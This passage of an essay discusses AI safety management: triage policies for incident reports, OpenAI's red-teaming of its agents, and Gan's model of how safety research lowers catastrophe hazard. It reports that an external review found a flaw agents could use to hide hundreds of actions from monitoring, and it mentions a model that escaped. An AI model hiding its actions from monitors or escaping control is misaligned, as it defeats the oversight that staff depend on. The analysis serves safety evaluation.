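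The supervisor could take reports in the order they arrived, choose at random, start with the highest priorities, or balance priority against covering many types of risk. Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months. The average potential damage in the reports that the supervisor handled, on an arbitrary scale, was:

| Policy | Average potential damage |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 |
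| Random | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| Priority balanced with variety | 458 |

The priority score is

p = ln(1 + a × d),

where a is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem, from 0 to 1, and d is the damage it could do. A near miss can therefore score highly even if nobody was hurt. The logarithm stops a few extreme reports from dominating the scores, but this could be a mistake if extreme events cause most of the harm. With a at 0.5, a report with potential damage of 100 scores 3.9 and one with potential damage of 1,000 scores 6.2. A supervisor with time for either two of the smaller problems or one of the larger would choose the two smaller ones, because their scores add up to 7.9, although the larger problem could do five times as much damage as both of them together.

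Cebrian and colleagues then let people respond to how the supervisor treated their reports. Groups sent more reports when the supervisor handled a larger share of them than expected, and fewer when it handled a smaller share. Under policies that favoured high-priority reports, experts gradually reported more, while ordinary users and public testers reported less. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back. Experts in the simulation never reported these two kinds of problems.

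Much of this follows from the settings, which assigned much higher typical damage to expert reports and divided the types of risk between the groups in advance. The feedback is still plausible, and shows how a reporting system could erode while it seemed to be working. A supervisor that ignored users would hear from fewer of them, and could take the drop in reports as a sign that users had fewer problems. Reading a random sample of low-priority reports each month would help guard against this.

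### Looking for weaknesses on purpose

A company can also create near misses by attacking its own defences under controlled conditions. OpenAI did this with its agents during its second pause in 2026.

According to The Straits Times, one flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by a lot of web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. For months, the fix did not reach the people who needed it, a little like United's warning to its own pilots.

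On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Such a fault is especially serious in a system that relies on alerts, because staff who see no alerts could assume that nothing is wrong. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked the repairs.

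Both exercises produced information about the safety margin without waiting for an agent to exploit the weaknesses. Accidents still played a part, however, since OpenAI organized its own attack after a model had escaped. The company would provide better evidence of a lasting change if it kept attacking its defences on a fixed schedule through a long quiet period and gave outsiders the access to check the results.

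Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, which a list of repaired faults doesn't show. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses, so if it found a similar share of all weaknesses, there are about 60. Together the teams have found 30 different weaknesses, so about 30 are undiscovered. This probably understates the number, because both teams will tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to spot. If a company saved money by hiring people with the same methods every time, the lists would overlap more and the system would look safer than it was.

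### What a year of safety research might be worth

Near misses and attacks reveal weaknesses in existing checks. Research could also make later systems safer, even if no accident or near miss prompts it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of competing laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

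Safety knowledge, S, grows by an amount σ each month, and the hazard rate at any level of AI capability is multiplied by

e^(−S).

Gan sets σ at about 0.086 when a laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. A year of research then adds 1.03 to S and multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. This reduction doesn't depend on an accident happening first or on repairing a particular failure.

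The 0.36 comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a measurement of what safety research achieves. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies developed AI at full speed, and at about 40% if governments limited the risk each company could take. Gan assumed that a one-year pause would bring the same improvement and chose σ to produce it.

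The link between the percentages and the 0.36 is easy to see once we convert the probabilities into cumulative hazards with

H = −ln(1 − P).

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 40% chance corresponds to 0.51, which is 37% as much. Holding a dangerous system during the pause adds about 0.02, so the year of research has to cut the remaining hazard slightly further, to 36% of its starting level. The 0.36 therefore comes almost entirely from the two original judgments. Gan also tried a lower starting risk of 25% but assumed the same proportional cut, so that version doesn't separately support the 0.36.

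Different assumptions about the pause change the result a great deal. The table follows from Gan's figures.

| Assumed risk after a one-year pause | Share of later hazard left by a year of research | Risk at the original pace | Risk once competing laboratories adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.46 | 86% | 89% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 0.27 | 63% | 66% |
| 15% | 0.21 | 51% | 59% |
| 6% | 0.13 | 32% | 44% |

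The last column is higher than the one before it in most rows because laboratories respond to changes in how productive safety research is. When safety research becomes more productive than in the starting case, they speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Rasmussen expected drivers with better brakes to respond similarly.

The model also assumes that half of the learning happens even with no computing power set aside for safety. If a laboratory stopped its dedicated research, the later hazard would still fall to about 60% of its previous level over a year. If it quadrupled that research from 5% to 20% of computing power, the hazard would fall to about 21%. Part of the apparent benefit of safety research therefore comes from the assumption that the hazard falls with time even without dedicated research.

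In the model, time helps only because people learn during it. If σ were zero, going slower would increase the total risk, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the period ended. A pause in which nobody did useful safety work would then be worse than no pause.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that knowledge neither fades nor goes out of date, so that a method that works on today's models would protect equally well against much more capable ones. If half of what a laboratory learned in a year no longer applied when it was needed, the multiplier would be about 0.60 instead of 0.36. People can forget research just as they forget accidents, and AI models change faster than nuclear plants do.

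Managers also lack a good signal for when they need more safety research. A company can count near misses and the faults its testers find, but it can't observe S, and cutting the research budget may have no visible effect for years. Gan holds the safety share at 5%. Serving customers adds nothing to a laboratory's payoff in the model, so a laboratory free to choose its own share would move computing power from serving customers to safety research. A real laboratory earns money from its customers, so its safety budget is under production pressure every month. A fixed minimum would protect that budget better if it applied to every competitor. In the model, raising the minimum to 25% would cut the risk from 75% to about 54%, even with the laboratories racing faster.
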